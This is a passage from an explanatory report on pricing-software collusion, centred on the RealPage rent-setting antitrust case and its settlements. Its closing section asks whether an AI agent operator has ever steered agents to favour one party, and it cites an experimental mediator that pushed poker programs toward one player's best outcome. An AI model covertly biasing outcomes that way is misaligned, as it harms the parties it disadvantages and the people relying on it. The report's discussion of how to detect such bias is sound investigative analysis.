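Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software's code, and they stress that their test can't show how coordinated prices arose. Someone may have programmed the software to maximise joint profits, or the software may have underestimated how many renters would leave after a rent increase. The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that a software company should want to recommend competitive prices, since landlords might reject a program that recommended excessive rents. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices become more profitable as more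 landlords join, which could help the company keep its customers.

A newer method, from *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), uses correlated equilibrium directly to find which rents could arise in a one-shot game under some pattern of information among the landlords. If the observed rents are too high for any such pattern, the landlords must be sustaining them by the threat of future punishment. The method could distinguish shared information from collusion without access to the code.

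### The case against RealPage

The US government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and its "guardrails" overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents. If the guardrails worked as alleged, RealPage was influencing rents as well as forecasting demand. The government also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings.

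RealPage says in its published reply that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents, and that it uses aggregated, anonymised data to estimate how renters respond to prices. It also points out that managers may follow, change or ignore any recommendation. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that managers accept 80% to 90% of recommendations.

The freedom to refuse the advice is a weaker defence when refusing alone would lose a landlord money. In the 10-apartment example, a landlord who ignored the advice to charge $1,100 would lose $300. The defence is stronger in the 12-apartment example, where a landlord who ignored the advice would gain $900, at least until the other landlord responded.

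RealPage and the government announced a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department lists its main terms:

- When recommending a rent, the software generally can't use competitors' confidential data.
- RealPage can train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.
- Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must set them individually.
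- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

The RealPage settlement includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025). Its terms mainly restrict data and software features, so they may not prevent high rents that arise in other ways. A program that used only a landlord's own data could still set rents too high if it underestimated how many renters would leave.

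Renters brought their own class action, and a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. That equals about three and a half months of the extra rent Calder-Wang and Kim estimate. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

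Other claims continue. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a settlement with Pinnacle, one of the property managers, that leaves the case against the other defendants open. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states are still pursuing their own claims, which RealPage argues the federal settlement has made moot. The District of Columbia has a separate case, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

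The equilibrium model fits this case less well than it fits the residency match. The evidence supports some coordination among users of the same software, but nobody has shown that RealPage chose among several equilibria. It may instead have changed the game by pooling information and adding guardrails, or led landlords to rents that were not an equilibrium.

### Whether anyone has documented an AI case

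Neither system involves an operator of AI agents choosing an equilibrium to favour one party over another. Marris and colleagues cite no such case to support their warning, and the closest experimental example is the mediator that steered poker-playing programs towards player 1's best outcome. RealPage's newer product uses AI models, but it advises human managers, and the alleged benefit went to landlords in general at the expense of renters.

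The lack of a documented case in this research is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because these studies don't survey what companies do. Finding out would take a systematic search of incident reports, court records and companies' own documents.

The residency match shows how an investigator could test for a biased choice. Roth and Peranson had the participants' rank-order lists and both algorithms, so they could change which side proposed and count whose placements changed. An investigator with an AI operator's code and input data could change the objective and count whose outcomes changed. Under the Pinnacle settlement, the company must let officials inspect the code of its own pricing software, which is part of what they would need for such a test.
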